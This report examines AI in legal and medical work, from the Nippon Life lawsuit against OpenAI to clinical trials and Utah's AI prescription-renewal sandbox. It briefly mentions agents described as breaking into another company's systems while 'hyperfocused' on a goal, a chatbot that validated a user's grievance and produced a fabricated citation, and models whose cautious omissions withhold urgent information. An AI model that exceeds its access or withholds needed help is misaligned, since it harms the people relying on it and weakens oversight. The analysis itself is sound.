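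These rules were once much looser. In 1842 New Hampshire gave every citizen over 21 the right to practise law, according to *Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work* (Kalish, 2026). Illinois was stricter, and in 1841 its Supreme Court rejected a brief signed by a litigant's unlicensed agent, saying the licensing law protected litigants from the "unskillfulness of pretenders". Companies later competed with lawyers for legal work, and in 1917 Illinois banned corporations from providing legal services. The rules protect clients from bad advice and lawyers from competition, and a court applying them to a chatbot has to decide which purpose matters.

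Nippon Life Insurance Company of America has asked a federal court in Illinois to decide the question. According to the company, Graciela Dela Torre settled a disability claim in January 2024. A year later, her lawyer told her that the release she had signed prevented her from reopening the case. She uploaded their correspondence to ChatGPT and asked whether she had been "gaslit", and it answered that she had. She fired her lawyers and used ChatGPT to write more than 60 filings, which contained one fabricated citation.

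In March 2026 Nippon sued OpenAI for interfering with the settlement, abusing the legal process and practising law without a licence. It wants $300,000 in compensation and $10 million in punitive damages, according to *OpenAI Sued for Unauthorized Practice of Law via ChatGPT*.

OpenAI has asked the judge to dismiss the case. It argues that ChatGPT is a helpful tool that gives people access to justice, and that a program that predicts words cannot have the knowledge or intent needed to interfere with a contract or abet an abuse. Nippon replies that the defendant is OpenAI, not ChatGPT, and that OpenAI showed its intent in how it trained the model. Nippon also cites a report in which OpenAI described agents that broke into another company's systems as "hyperfocused" on a goal. Kalish thinks OpenAI is making conflicting claims about ChatGPT's ability and its intent. But a program could write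 a competent brief without intending anything, so the claims are compatible. Neither claim settles whether writing the brief counts as practising law.

The case was still pending on October 9, 2026. Nippon sued under the older law for unlicensed individuals rather than the 1917 ban on corporations practicing law, which Kalish calls the obvious fit. Even a clear win for OpenAI could therefore leave open whether the 1917 law covers chatbots.

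Nippon was also Dela Torre's opponent, and the licensing rules exist chiefly to protect clients. A New York bill would instead let affected users sue when a chatbot poses as a licensed professional. Stanford Law School's *Designed to Cross* treats this as a product design problem and argues that developers should design systems to refuse to go from giving legal information to practicing law. Such a refusal might have stopped Dela Torre, but it would also turn away people who have no one else to ask.

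Rules differ elsewhere. In England, giving legal advice and writing to an opponent do not count as conducting litigation, so a chatbot that only advises on a debt does not break the rule against conducting litigation without a licence. Garfield needs its licence for formal steps such as issuing a claim. Utah and Arizona have opened legal services to new kinds of business, including technology-based ones, and Utah has also waived medical licensing rules for a trial in which AI renews prescriptions.

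### Who gains from an imperfect service

Many people already use AI for legal work without waiting for permission. Kalish cites two studies that found signs of AI writing in more than 18% of filings by people without a lawyer, and the share has risen every year since ChatGPT's release.

Taquidir's case shows what they stand to gain. Young says that Taquidir could not afford lawyers and would have had no case without Garfield, so her alternative to an imperfect service was losing £7,000. Dela Torre, by contrast, already had a lawyer. If Nippon's account is right, the lawyer gave her the correct answer, and AI harmed her by giving her a worse one that she preferred.

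However, not everyone without an adviser will be as lucky as Taquidir. A person who has never read a court's rules may not notice even an obvious mistake. In September 2026 an English judge dealt with a 300-page written argument that ChatGPT had drafted for a litigant. The limit was 20 pages, and the litigant remained responsible for the document, as gexall (2026) reports on the Civil Litigation Brief website. The opponent and the court also bear part of the cost of such documents.

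The objection that laypeople cannot spot errors therefore applies most strongly to a general chatbot, which leaves the user to check the law. Garfield mostly asks its clients to check facts they know first-hand, and the £10,000 ceiling limits what a mistake can cost. Clients would face a greater risk of errors if Garfield's lawyers began checking only a sample of its work, but without the firm many of them would recover nothing.

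The stakes are higher at LawFairy, a second AI firm, which the SRA authorised in February 2026 to handle immigration matters. It applies fixed rules to eligibility questions and flags cases that call for judgement so a human can review them. Sönke Lund, who chairs an International Bar Association working group on AI, told Thomas that such a system may fail to recognise that an exception applies. An applicant wrongly told that no visa route is open may never apply, and then no official or judge would see the mistake.

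## Trials of language models against doctors, alone and together

Researchers have run far more controlled trials of language models in medicine than in law. The models beat doctors by a wide margin on difficult written cases, but the margin shrinks as the tests get closer to real care. Most of these trials used models that developers have since replaced, so the scores are partly out of date. The findings about how doctors and patients use a model's advice may hold for longer.

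### Written cases

The widest margin between a model and doctors comes from Microsoft's MAI Diagnostic Orchestrator (MAI-DxO), which has one language model play a panel of five doctors. One ranks the likely diseases, one chooses tests, one argues against the leading diagnosis, one watches the costs, and one checks the panel's work. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) tested it on 304 difficult cases from the New England Journal of Medicine.

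Each case opened with two or three sentences about the patient. The doctor or model being tested then had to ask questions, order tests and decide when to commit to a diagnosis. A separate model held the full case file and revealed only the information requested. If the file did not mention a test that was ordered, this model made up a plausible result, because answering "not available" would have hinted that the test was the wrong one to order.

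MAI-DxO, running on OpenAI's o3, got 80% of the cases right at about $2,400 per case, and a more expensive version got 85.5%. On the 56 newest cases, 21 American and British doctors averaged 20% at about $3,000 per case, and the best of them reached 41%. Without the panel, o3 scored 78.6% at $7,850 per case, so the panel mainly saved money. In one case, a patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitiser. On its own, o3 settled on antibiotic poisoning, ordered a brain scan and got the diagnosis wrong, at a cost of $3,431. The panel asked about hand sanitiser first and got the diagnosis right for $795.

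The doctors were at a disadvantage. They were all generalists, who would normally refer many such patients to a specialist, and Nori and colleagues barred them from looking anything up in case they found the published answers. A hospital team might have been a fairer comparison.

The choice of cases is a bigger problem. The journal publishes them because they are hard and instructive, and none of the patients was healthy or had a harmless complaint. Nori and colleagues therefore could not measure how often the system diagnoses a serious disease that a patient doesn't have. In a clinic where most people have minor illnesses, such false alarms could lead to many needless scans and biopsies.

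The study has since passed peer review and now covers two sets of cases, according to International Business Times UK's *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing* (2026). WFMD's *Microsoft AI beats doctors in simulated diagnosis test* (2026) puts the AI's accuracy at 83%. All the testing is still simulated. Current models are stronger than o3 and would probably score higher, but a higher score on the same kind of case would not show how often they raise false alarms.

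### From actors to patients

Doctors usually have to get the facts from a patient rather than a file. Google's AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer) interviews patients by text chat. In earlier studies it questioned trained actors, as medical students do in exams, and its diagnostic reasoning matched or beat that of primary care doctors. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) tested it on real patients, who can be anxious or vague in ways that scripted actors are not. Two patients had to leave the study because they wanted to discuss something other than the complaint on their appointment record.

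One hundred adults completed a chat with AMIE up to five days before an urgent care appointment at a Boston clinic. A doctor watched every chat live, ready to stop it. Each patient's clinician received the transcript and AMIE's list of possible diagnoses before the visit. AMIE ran on Gemini 2.5 Pro for the first 50 chats and then on the faster Gemini 2.5 Flash. Google has since replaced both models.

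The supervising doctors stopped none of the 100 chats, but they did speak up three times, including once to correct AMIE for placing a past operation in the future and once to clarify when the patient should seek emergency care. By the rule of three, 100 chats without a stop are compatible with up to 3% of chats being dangerous, which would be far too many for an unsupervised service.

Eight weeks later, three doctors worked out each patient's final diagnosis from the medical records. AMIE had included that diagnosis among its first seven suggestions in 88 of 98 cases, and its top suggestion was right in 55. Evaluators who did not know who had written each plan rated AMIE and the clinicians about equal on diagnosis and on the safety of their treatment plans, but found the clinicians' plans more practical and cost-effective.

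This comparison is not fully independent, because the clinicians could read AMIE's list before writing their own. In 52 of the 98 cases no test confirmed the diagnosis, so the "final" diagnosis was often the opinion of someone who may have seen AMIE's suggestions. AMIE's accuracy was somewhat higher in those cases. But the clinicians could examine the patient and AMIE could not, which makes its near-parity with them more impressive.

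The selection of patients also favoured AMIE. The clinic had already ruled out emergencies, and the researchers excluded people who were pregnant, had mental health complaints, could not use a computer or did not have English as their main language. The study had no comparison group without AMIE, so it cannot show whether the chats improved patients' health.

### Clinics in Kenya and Nigeria

The largest trials in everyday care took place at Penda Health, a company with 16 clinics in and around Nairobi. Most of its patients see clinical officers, who have three years of academic training and are not doctors. Penda's tool, AI Consult, uses OpenAI's GPT-4o to review the clinician's notes during the visit. A green mark means the model found no problems, and a yellow bell marks advice the clinician may ignore. A red alert blocks the screen until the clinician has read and acknowledged it.

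*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 39,849 visits to clinicians with and without AI Consult. Doctors who reviewed the notes found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in the group with AI Consult. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of that group's patients said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Several of the researchers worked for Penda or OpenAI.

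In a later randomised trial, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. Experts judged whether each patient's treatment had failed within 14 days. It failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) in the group with AI Consult and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) in the group without it.

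Before adjustment, failure was slightly less common without AI, but the two groups were spread unevenly across the clinics. One clinic contributed 585 patients without the tool and 90 with it, while another contributed 24 without it and 329 with it. After adjusting for clinic and clinician, Agweyu and colleagues estimated that the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI. The 95% confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher, so the trial did not establish a benefit.

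The researchers conclude that any benefit is probably modest, but their estimate does not rule out a large one. It ranges from 13 fewer treatment failures per 1,000 patients to one more. Since only about 20 patients per 1,000 had a treatment failure to begin with, 13 fewer would be a major improvement. The reviewers did not blame the tool for any of the 33 hospital admissions and deaths during the trial, but these were too rare to compare between the groups. Detecting a modest difference would take more than 100,000 patients.

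A tool can also help a few patients greatly while hardly changing the 14-day failure rate. Michigan Public (2026) quotes a Penda clinician who credits AI Consult with catching a child's condition that she would otherwise have missed. A specialist confirmed the diagnosis, and the child may need surgery.

GPT-4o was already a fairly old model in 2025. Penda chose it partly because it answered quickly, and busy clinicians will not wait for slow advice. A current model would probably give better advice, but care would improve only if the clinicians acted on it.

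Reviewers in the randomised trial also rated the AI group's notes higher. The odds that a note recorded an appropriate diagnosis were 74% higher with the tool. A study from Nigeria gives reason to be careful with such ratings. In *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026), health workers at two clinics in Kano wrote a care plan for each of 660 patients, then revised it after feedback from an LLM. A physician examined and treated each patient, and afterwards graded both versions without being told which the AI had influenced. A software error spoiled the blinding at first, so the grades come only from later patients.

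After getting the LLM's feedback, the health workers changed their prescriptions for 54% of patients, and they said it had helped them give better care in 95% of visits. But the physicians found errors in 64% of the original plans and no significant improvement in the revised ones. The share of plans with a missing medicine fell by 2.5 percentage points from 38%, while the number of useless tests rose by about a quarter.

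For 59 of these patients, academic doctors who had never met them graded the plans from the written notes. They saw a clear benefit, with the share of plans containing an error falling by 16 percentage points after revision. The physicians who had examined the same patients saw a drop of less than 4 points, which could be due to chance. A model can apparently make a record more complete and consistent without making it much more accurate about the patient's condition. Penda's reviewers also worked from notes, so they could not have detected this problem.

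The academic doctors may still have been right. Much of the disagreement was about patients with uncontrolled high blood pressure, for whom the LLM recommended more treatment. The academics had more training and may have understood the long-term risks better, or the local physicians may have known that these patients would not keep up the treatment. Also, the health workers were not treating anyone in this study, so they may have taken less care than usual.

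In both countries, a person made every decision and the AI commented on it. These trials tested AI as an assistant, so they provide little evidence about what would happen if a model's prescriptions took effect without a person checking them.

### Errors of omission

A correct diagnosis can still come with a harmful plan. For a simple bladder infection, a good plan includes a urine test, a standard antibiotic and advice on when to come back. If a model identifies the infection but leaves out that advice, a patient whose infection spreads may wait too long to return.

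In *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark to measure this kind of harm. They adapted 100 cases in which a primary care doctor had written to a specialist for advice, and listed 4,249 actions that someone might recommend. At least three doctors rated each action from 1 to 9. Leaving out an action rated 7 or higher counts as a harm of omission, and recommending one rated 3 or lower counts as a harm of commission. An error counts as severe only if all the raters agreed that it was.

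The main score combines two measures. Precision (P) is the share of the recommended actions that the experts considered appropriate, and recall (R) is the share of the appropriate actions that the model recommended. More dangerous errors weigh more in both. The combined score is

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

which is low whenever either part is low. A model with a precision of 0.9 and a recall of 0.5 scores only 0.64, so it can't do well by saying little and being right about it.

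Wu and colleagues have kept the benchmark up to date, with tests running into June 2026. They tested 20 notable language models and four medical search tools. Following the AI's advice directly risked severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system. Omissions caused more than 80% of the severe errors. The four medical tools, which look up guidelines and journal articles before answering, made the fewest errors. All the models did worse when the researchers changed details of a case that should not have affected the answer.

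These rates measure potential harm, since no patient followed the advice. The automatic grader also often counted an omission when a plan implied an action without stating it. Many of the omissions concerned counselling and follow-up, which a doctor might handle in conversation. The figures for individual systems therefore probably overstate the real danger, but they are useful for comparing systems.

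Recommending nothing would have risked severe harm in 37% of the cases, a higher rate than for any of the systems. For a patient who faces months of waiting for a specialist, getting no recommendation may be the relevant comparison.

*IatroBench* (2026) points to the same weakness. All six models tested scored worse on harmful omissions than on harmful advice. GPT-5.2 averaged 1.13 for omissions and 0.09 for advice, on scales where higher is worse. The grader was a version of Anthropic's Claude Opus, and the Opus model in the test got the best omission score, so the ranking may be biased. The finding that models do worse on omissions is more credible, because Wu and colleagues also found it using a different grader.

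A model that declines to answer avoids inventing facts, but in medicine it can also withhold information that a patient urgently needs. Training a model to be cautious may therefore reduce the errors that get publicity while increasing errors that nobody traces back to the model.

Some omissions occur because the model lacks information about the patient. A language model cannot press on a painful abdomen, and it can notice that a patient has gone pale in the waiting room only if someone tells it or gives it a camera. In the Microsoft study, the second model supplied the examination findings in words, so the study did not test whether they would have been collected correctly. Abaluck and colleagues checked how much the quality of this information matters by giving their LLM the symptoms recorded by the physician instead of those recorded by the health worker. Its feedback improved, but this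 closed only a small part of the gap between the health workers' plans and the physicians'.

### When members of the public ask

Many people who consult a model have no clinician to collect the facts for them. Bean and colleagues at the University of Oxford studied this situation in a randomised trial published in Nature Medicine in 2026. They gave members of the public descriptions of medical problems and asked them to work out what was wrong and where to seek help. The models did well when given the descriptions directly. People who used the models did no better than those who did not use AI, according to a Russian news report, Hi-News.ru's *Почему ИИ не подскажет вам правильный диагноз, хотя знает больше врачей* (2026).

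The report attributes the failure to the conversation, not to the models' medical knowledge. People left out details that the model needed, and did not always recognise the right condition when the model mentioned it. A test that gives a model a complete description avoids both problems, so it can make a chatbot look much safer for the public than it is.

One objection is that the participants were acting out someone else's illness. A person with a real headache knows how it feels and has a stronger reason to read the reply carefully. The models tested are also old by now. A chatbot that asks good questions before it answers should miss less information, and AMIE's results with real patients suggest that this works, at least for people who are comfortable with a computer and have a doctor watching.

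Google has studied the idea further in *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026). From November 2025 to May 2026, volunteers used the Google Health app to prepare for a medical appointment. Some used one of two versions of a structured agent that guided them through the preparation, and others used a chatbot with minimal instructions. The study can show whether the guidance helps, but not whether patients are better off with AI than without it, because everyone used a language model.

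### Doctors who check a model

Hospitals usually count on a doctor to catch a model's errors. For *The Doctor Will (Still) See You Now*, Aránguiz Dias, Jafari and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 people who develop, install or use medical AI in the United States. They found that systems sold as autonomous work under near-total human oversight in practice. The safety of these systems therefore depends on how well people oversee them.

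In a randomised trial that Ethan Goh and colleagues published in 2024, doctors diagnosed written cases with or without access to a language model, and those who had access did worse than the model alone. A common reply was that the doctors had little practice with chatbots, while the researchers had written careful prompts for the model. Written cases also prevent doctors from using what a model lacks, such as a physical examination or years of knowing the patient.

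Goh is also a senior author of the NOHARM paper, which includes a similar experiment with a much newer model. In it, Wu and colleagues gave 101 American generalists six cases each. The doctors handled two with conventional resources, two with OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and two with any tool they liked. They wrote better plans with AI than without it, but still scored below many AI systems working alone. The gap remained after more than a year in which the models improved and doctors presumably became more familiar with them.

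The transcripts suggest why. When doctors used the model, they averaged 1.8 exchanges with it per case, and they often left its good suggestions out of their plans. If they had added all of GPT-5.4's suggestions to their own ideas, they would have scored higher than they did and higher than the model alone, so they had evidently thought of things that it missed. This supports having doctors and models work together, although these doctors got only part of the benefit.

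The scoring may exaggerate the doctors' failure, because it rewards long, complete plans and a busy doctor may not write down steps she would take routinely. Wu and colleagues also used eight language models to draw up the list of possible actions before the specialists rated them, which may favour actions that models tend to suggest. The cases came from written requests for advice, so the specialists who originally answered them had not examined the patients either.

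Penda's clinicians also sometimes ignored good advice. An expert panel reviewed 1,000 of AI Consult's red alerts and judged 92% of them mostly or entirely safe and appropriate. The clinicians followed the advice fully in 20% of cases, partly in 57% and not at all in 23%. The panel considered their response justified in only 28%.

The opposite mistake, automation bias, is more familiar. In a randomised trial in Pakistan, Ihsan Qazi and colleagues gave some doctors advice from a language model with deliberate errors added. These doctors made worse diagnoses than doctors given advice without them. Because the researchers planted the errors, they knew what the doctors should have caught, but the trial doesn't show how often a good model would make such errors by itself. Doctors might also be more careful with a real patient than with a written case.

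Abaluck and colleagues studied how community health workers responded to an LLM's own mistakes rather than planted ones. The LLM made 3.75 recommendations per patient, which were about as likely to move the tests and prescriptions away from the physician's choices as towards them. The health workers followed about a third of the recommendations and were only slightly better than chance at picking the helpful ones. They had been trained to treat the feedback as potentially flawed, but reported an error in just 0.5% of visits. Reporting an error meant extra paperwork, which may partly explain the low rate. Doctors would presumably filter the advice better, since they have much more training than community health workers.

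A little arithmetic shows how much a supervisor has to achieve. Suppose that a model errs in a share e of cases, that the doctor catches a share c of those errors, and that the doctor wrongly overrules a share w of the correct answers. Together they err in

e(1 − c) + (1 − e)w

of all cases. The doctor reduces the number of errors only if ec is greater than (1 − e)w. If the model errs in 5% of cases and the doctor catches half of those errors, wrongly overruling about 2.6% of the correct answers cancels the benefit. If the model errs in 1% of cases, about 0.5% is enough.

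So as models improve, a doctor whose skill stays the same adds less and can eventually do harm. Philip Young of Garfield.Law made much the same complaint about lawyers who check his system's drafts. But the formula gives all errors equal weight. A doctor who catches one fatal overdose and introduces several trivial mistakes has still made patients safer. Supervision is therefore easiest to defend where the doctor focuses on the few decisions that could cause serious harm, or knows something the model doesn't.

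The claim that a doctor's supervision makes a system safe is too general. The doctors who supervised AMIE had one chat to watch and clear rules for stopping it. That is expensive, and very different from glancing at an alert between patients. A hospital that wants to rely on its doctors' checks should measure how many errors they catch, as Garfield could with its lawyers. High agreement between doctors and a model, such as the rates from Utah's prescription pilot, is not enough to show that the checks work.

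### Losing the skill to check

Doctors may also get worse at checking if they stop practising. In 2025, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues published evidence of this from several colonoscopy centres in Poland that had introduced AI to mark possible growths on the screen during examinations. When doctors there worked without the AI, they found precancerous growths in a smaller share of patients than they had before the centres introduced it.

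This was an observational study that compared two periods, so something else may have changed between them, such as the doctors' workload or the mix of patients. The AI was an image recognition system, not a language model. Spotting a growth on video depends on constant visual attention, which may fade faster than the ability to reason about a case. But people who rely on language models probably also lose skills they no longer use.

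In *Large Language Models and User Trust*, Choudhury and Chaudhry (2024) worry more about students than about experienced doctors, because students might delegate their reasoning to a model before they have learned to do it themselves. The paper offers an argument, not an experiment, but the concern is plausible. In 10 years, a hospital could find that a fully licensed doctor it employs as a supervisor has never worked through a difficult case alone.

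The effect may depend on when the AI gives its advice. The Polish system pointed to a growth while the doctor was still looking for it. AI Consult comments after the clinician has written something down, so the human makes the first attempt. Korom and colleagues found that the share of visits in which the AI group's first entry triggered a red alert fell from 45% to 35% during their study. They take this as a sign that the clinicians were learning, but the clinicians may instead have learned to write notes that don't trigger alerts. Testing the clinicians on new cases with the tool switched off would show which explanation is right.

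## Utah's trial of prescription renewals by AI

In the clinical trials described so far, a person decided what each patient received and the AI only advised. Utah has approved a trial that would remove that person in stages. Since January 2026, people in Utah have been able to ask Doctronic's AI system to renew a prescription. In the later stages, the system would send its approval to the pharmacy before a doctor reads it. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026) describes the trial as the first state-approved program in the country in which an AI system may legally take part in decisions about prescription renewals.

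Utah law reserves prescribing for licensed professionals, so Doctronic needed an exemption. It got one through a regulatory sandbox, in which a government temporarily waives certain rules so that a company can try a new product under monitoring. Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which the legislature created in 2024, runs the sandbox, but the agency that enforces a rule must also sign any waiver of it. For Doctronic, that agency was the Division of Professional Licensing.

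### One renewal, step by step

Utah's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* sets out the terms. The parties signed it on October 23 and 24, 2025, although it is still titled a draft. Suppose a woman with high blood pressure is running out of lisinopril, one of the drugs the system may renew. She opens a free account on Doctronic's website and proves her identity through an outside verification company, so that she can't collect extra pills under several names. She then photographs the pill bottle or an old label. Software reads the drug, dose and prescribing details and compares the name on the label with her verified identity. If it can't read the label or the names don't match, the system turns her away and gives her an email address for technical support.

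Next, the system queries Surescripts, a database of prescription records. If her doctor has changed the dose since the pharmacy printed that label, the case goes to a clinician licensed in Utah.

The system then questions her on eight topics. It confirms the drug, the dose, how she takes it and what condition it treats. It asks whether the drug is working and whether she has noticed side effects (a dry cough is a common one with lisinopril). It checks for interactions with anything else she takes, including supplements. It asks about recent illnesses and whether she has had the blood tests that patients on the drug need. Finally, it asks about allergies and symptoms of her condition.

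If clinical guidelines support a renewal, the system sends the pharmacy an order for 30, 60 or 90 days. If the case is complicated or the patient's answers conflict, the system passes the case to a doctor. The patient can ask for a human at any point. The pharmacist can see that an AI generated the renewal and can refer it to a Doctronic doctor. A second language model also reviews every conversation for quality and safety.

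The system may renew only what a licensed clinician has already prescribed. It cannot change a dose or renew controlled substances such as opioids. The original list of drugs it could renew had 192 entries, including antidepressants, birth control pills, blood thinners and vitamins. After a limited number of renewals, the patient has to see a clinician in person or by video.

These steps protect fairly well against a false identity or an outdated label, but less well against health problems the patient doesn't know about. For example, a woman whose kidneys are slowly failing may feel well and answer all the questions honestly.

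### From checking everyone to checking a sample

In phase one, which covers the first 250 patients, a licensed doctor reviews every renewal before it reaches the pharmacy. In phase two, which covers the next 1,000 patients, the system sends renewals directly to the pharmacy, and doctors review every decision afterwards. In phase three, doctors review 5–10% of renewals each month. Unattended operation therefore starts in phase two, when a patient may take a wrongly renewed drug before a doctor finds the mistake.

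Accounts differ on how many cases will be reviewed in phase two. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the company will check 10% of them. But the signed agreement requires a review of every case, and the state repeated in April 2026 that doctors would review phase-two prescriptions soon after the system issued them.

In phase three, doctors would be slow to detect rare errors. If one renewal in 1,000 were dangerous and doctors read 5% of renewals, they would see about one dangerous renewal for every 20,000 that Doctronic issued. They would miss the other 19, though complaints and pharmacists would presumably reveal some of those.

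The agreement lists what Doctronic must measure, such as how often doctors agree with the AI, but sets no pass mark for moving to the next phase. The state has since tightened the conditions. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, each group of drugs now advances separately, after the system has filled 250 prescriptions in that group and the office has given its approval. Under the old rule, the trial could have moved on after 250 cases across all 192 drugs, an average of 1.3 per drug, with hardly any evidence about blood thinners. If the groups are the nine classes in the drug list, they would need 2,250 prescriptions in total.

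### What the state waived

The licensing division agreed not to act against Doctronic for unlicensed practice when its AI authorises renewals under the agreement. It made a similar promise to any clinician working for Doctronic who relies on the AI, serves only as the named prescriber and does not deal directly with the patient or another health care provider. The agreement also exempts the system from the requirement that telehealth services keep medical records and make them available to patients, but Doctronic must log every decision.

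The waiver for named prescribers is hard to reconcile with what the state tells the public. In its published answers, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy says that every renewal carries a licensed doctor's name, so an accountable practitioner stands behind it, and that the licensing standards for these professionals have not changed. But under the agreement, the division will not discipline a doctor who only lends their name. The waiver does not cover a doctor who phones the patient to check something, so doctors may best protect their licences by staying uninvolved. The waiver probably does not protect the doctors who review renewals in phase one, because they do more than lend their names.

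Patients keep every legal remedy they had before, and privacy law and federal law still apply. Doctronic must tell patients that they are dealing with AI and how to complain to the state, and it must report to the office every month. Either side can end the agreement at any time and for any reason. If someone sues the state over Doctronic's work, the company bears the cost.

But Doctronic's terms of service made patients give up most of their right to sue. The office's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) of May 6 noted that the terms denied any liability for malpractice and capped each claim at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. It proposed deleting the malpractice clause and lifting the cap for renewals. The office now states publicly that companies in the sandbox may not broadly disclaim liability for medical harm, and that they must carry malpractice insurance covering AI or insure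 themselves. These protections came after the launch. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* quotes a commentary by Michelle Mello of Stanford, who had found the contract unclear about Doctronic's accountability if its errors injure patients.

### What the doctors thought of the AI's decisions

In May 2026, the state published results for the trial's first five months. TechTarget reports that the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and escalated the other 28% to a doctor. Reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and 69% of the escalations. For every 1,000 requests, these rates give the following numbers:

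| | Doctor agreed | Doctor disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| AI recommended renewal (720) | 655 | 65 |
| AI escalated the case (280) | 193 | 87 |

The 87 unnecessary escalations took up doctors' time and may have kept patients waiting. The 65 disputed renewals matter more for safety, because without a doctor's review the patients would have received the drugs. In these cases the doctor wanted more information before renewing, such as a laboratory result.

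A second doctor then reviewed the disputed renewals and usually thought the extra information was unnecessary. Fierce Healthcare reports that in 97% of cases at least one of the two doctors found the renewal appropriate. That would leave about 22 of the 65 disputed renewals that neither doctor found appropriate.

The 97% figure is less impressive than it looks, because only the disputed renewals seem to have had a second review. A second doctor might have objected to some of the 655 that the first doctor approved. If a renewal counts as appropriate when either doctor approves it, a second review raises the figure even when the doctors disagree at random. If two doctors each rejected 9% of renewals at random, at least one of them would approve 99% (1 − 0.09²).

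Doctors disagree with one another, so 100% agreement with an AI is not a sensible target. In its current guidance, *Regulatory Relief Process*, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy expects companies to report both how often reviewers disagree with the AI and a measured rate of disagreement between human reviewers. If two doctors working separately also differed on 9% of renewals, the AI's result would look much better.

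Utah has set a stricter standard for a later trial. Legion Health, which renews prescriptions for psychiatric drugs, must reach more than 98% agreement on its first 250 requests and more than 99% on the next 1,000, according to the Utah Department of Commerce. That allows at most four disagreements in the first group and nine in the second. Neither 91% nor 97% would pass, although a request for more information might not count as a disagreement in Legion's trial.

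About three months into the trial, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported how serious the disagreements were. Doctronic had graded them on a published scale of medical risk, and none ranked above "minor-to-moderate". Neither the company nor the public had reported a serious safety incident. This is reassuring about the cases that the doctors questioned, but the company was grading its own system, and the grades would not cover cases in which the doctor and the AI made the same mistake.

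An outside team also tried to make the system misbehave and found potential vulnerabilities. The office concluded that the safeguards make harm to typical users much less likely and that hard stops prevent the system from dispensing controlled drugs. But people who want a drug they shouldn't have are not typical users. The identity check, the label and the pharmacy records make it harder for them to get it, but a person with a genuine prescription could still lie about symptoms to keep it going. People can lie to doctors too, but a doctor can sometimes examine them or order a test.

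### Why agreement does not establish safety

If none of the system's recommendations for the first 250 patients are dangerous, the true rate of dangerous recommendations could still be as high as 1.2%, by the rule of three. If there are also none in phase two, the upper limit for all 1,250 patients is 3/1,250, or 0.24%. At 100,000 renewals a year, that rate would mean 240 dangerous renewals.

Even these limits assume that the reviewer recognises every dangerous renewal. According to TechTarget, the doctors judged whether a renewal was appropriate from the information the AI had gathered. If the AI did not ask about something important, or the patient did not know it, the AI and the doctor could both approve a harmful renewal, and the case would count as agreement. For example, an antidepressant can be risky for a patient with bipolar disorder, and she may not mention that she was diagnosed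 after the original prescription.

Fierce Healthcare points out that the sample was small and that Doctronic's own physicians did the reviewing. The office has started an independent review, which would remove that conflict of interest. The review would fill in missing information only if the reviewers looked at patients' medical records or contacted the patients.

Doctronic could also raise the agreement rate without making anyone safer. Co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more renewals now that doctors have judged some escalations too cautious. Tuning might eliminate many of the 87 unnecessary escalations, but it could also turn some of the 193 justified ones into approvals, so the tuned version would need a new test. The state has written that it welcomes the caution and is not rushing to reduce it.

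Researchers could get better evidence by comparing side effects, hospital admissions and weeks without medicine between Doctronic's patients and similar patients who renew in the usual way. This would probably take far more than 1,250 patients. The Kenyan trial of AI advice enrolled more than 9,000 and still could not establish a benefit.

Utah has little evidence of benefit so far either, because it scheduled most outcome measures for the later phases. Patients and pharmacists have told the office that they value service at any hour and in several languages. Doctronic's founders and the state also cite an estimate that 125,000 Americans die each year because they do not take their medicines as prescribed. Matt Pavelle, another founder, attributes about 30% of the problem to difficulty in getting a prescription filled, including the cost of the medicine. Quicker renewals will not help people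 who stop taking a drug because of its price or side effects.

### The dispute over medical records

Critics of the trial object that Doctronic does not have to see a patient's full medical record. Surescripts shows which drugs pharmacies have dispensed. A doctor's electronic record may also contain laboratory results, new diagnoses, a pregnancy, or a note that a hospital stopped the drug. In its May memorandum, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy considered three responses:

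- Doctronic could renew a prescription only after retrieving the patient's record or holding a free video appointment.
- Doctronic would have to recommend one of these steps on the first or second visit and record the reason if the patient refused.
- The trial would continue unchanged.

The office recommended the second option. It argued that ordinary renewals often happen without full records too. Telehealth companies renew prescriptions for patients they have never met, and busy clinics give each request limited review. Utah pharmacists may issue an emergency refill from their own records. The office also estimated that 22% of Utah adults have no primary care provider, and feared that a strict rule would exclude the people who could benefit most.

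This last argument seems weaker than the others. Under the strict option, patients without a record could have had the free appointment, so it would have excluded only those who refused the appointment. The office itself concedes that the comparison with pharmacists also has limits. A pharmacist talks to customers face to face and may know them. An emergency refill covers a patient until a doctor is available, but Doctronic manages long-term illnesses, where changes in laboratory results over time matter most.

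The comparison with busy clinics is stronger. If a covering doctor normally approves a renewal after a glance at the screen, eight sets of questions could be a more careful check. But the office admits there is little national data on how closely doctors review renewals, so nobody knows what standard the AI has to beat.

The office also argued that its drug list already excludes medicines that require routine laboratory monitoring, which would make records less important. But the same memorandum calls for current laboratory results before the system renews the blood thinners apixaban, rivaroxaban and clopidogrel, and for a blood test within 30 days of the first refill of chlorthalidone, a blood pressure drug. It also notes that kidney function matters for metformin, a diabetes drug on the list.

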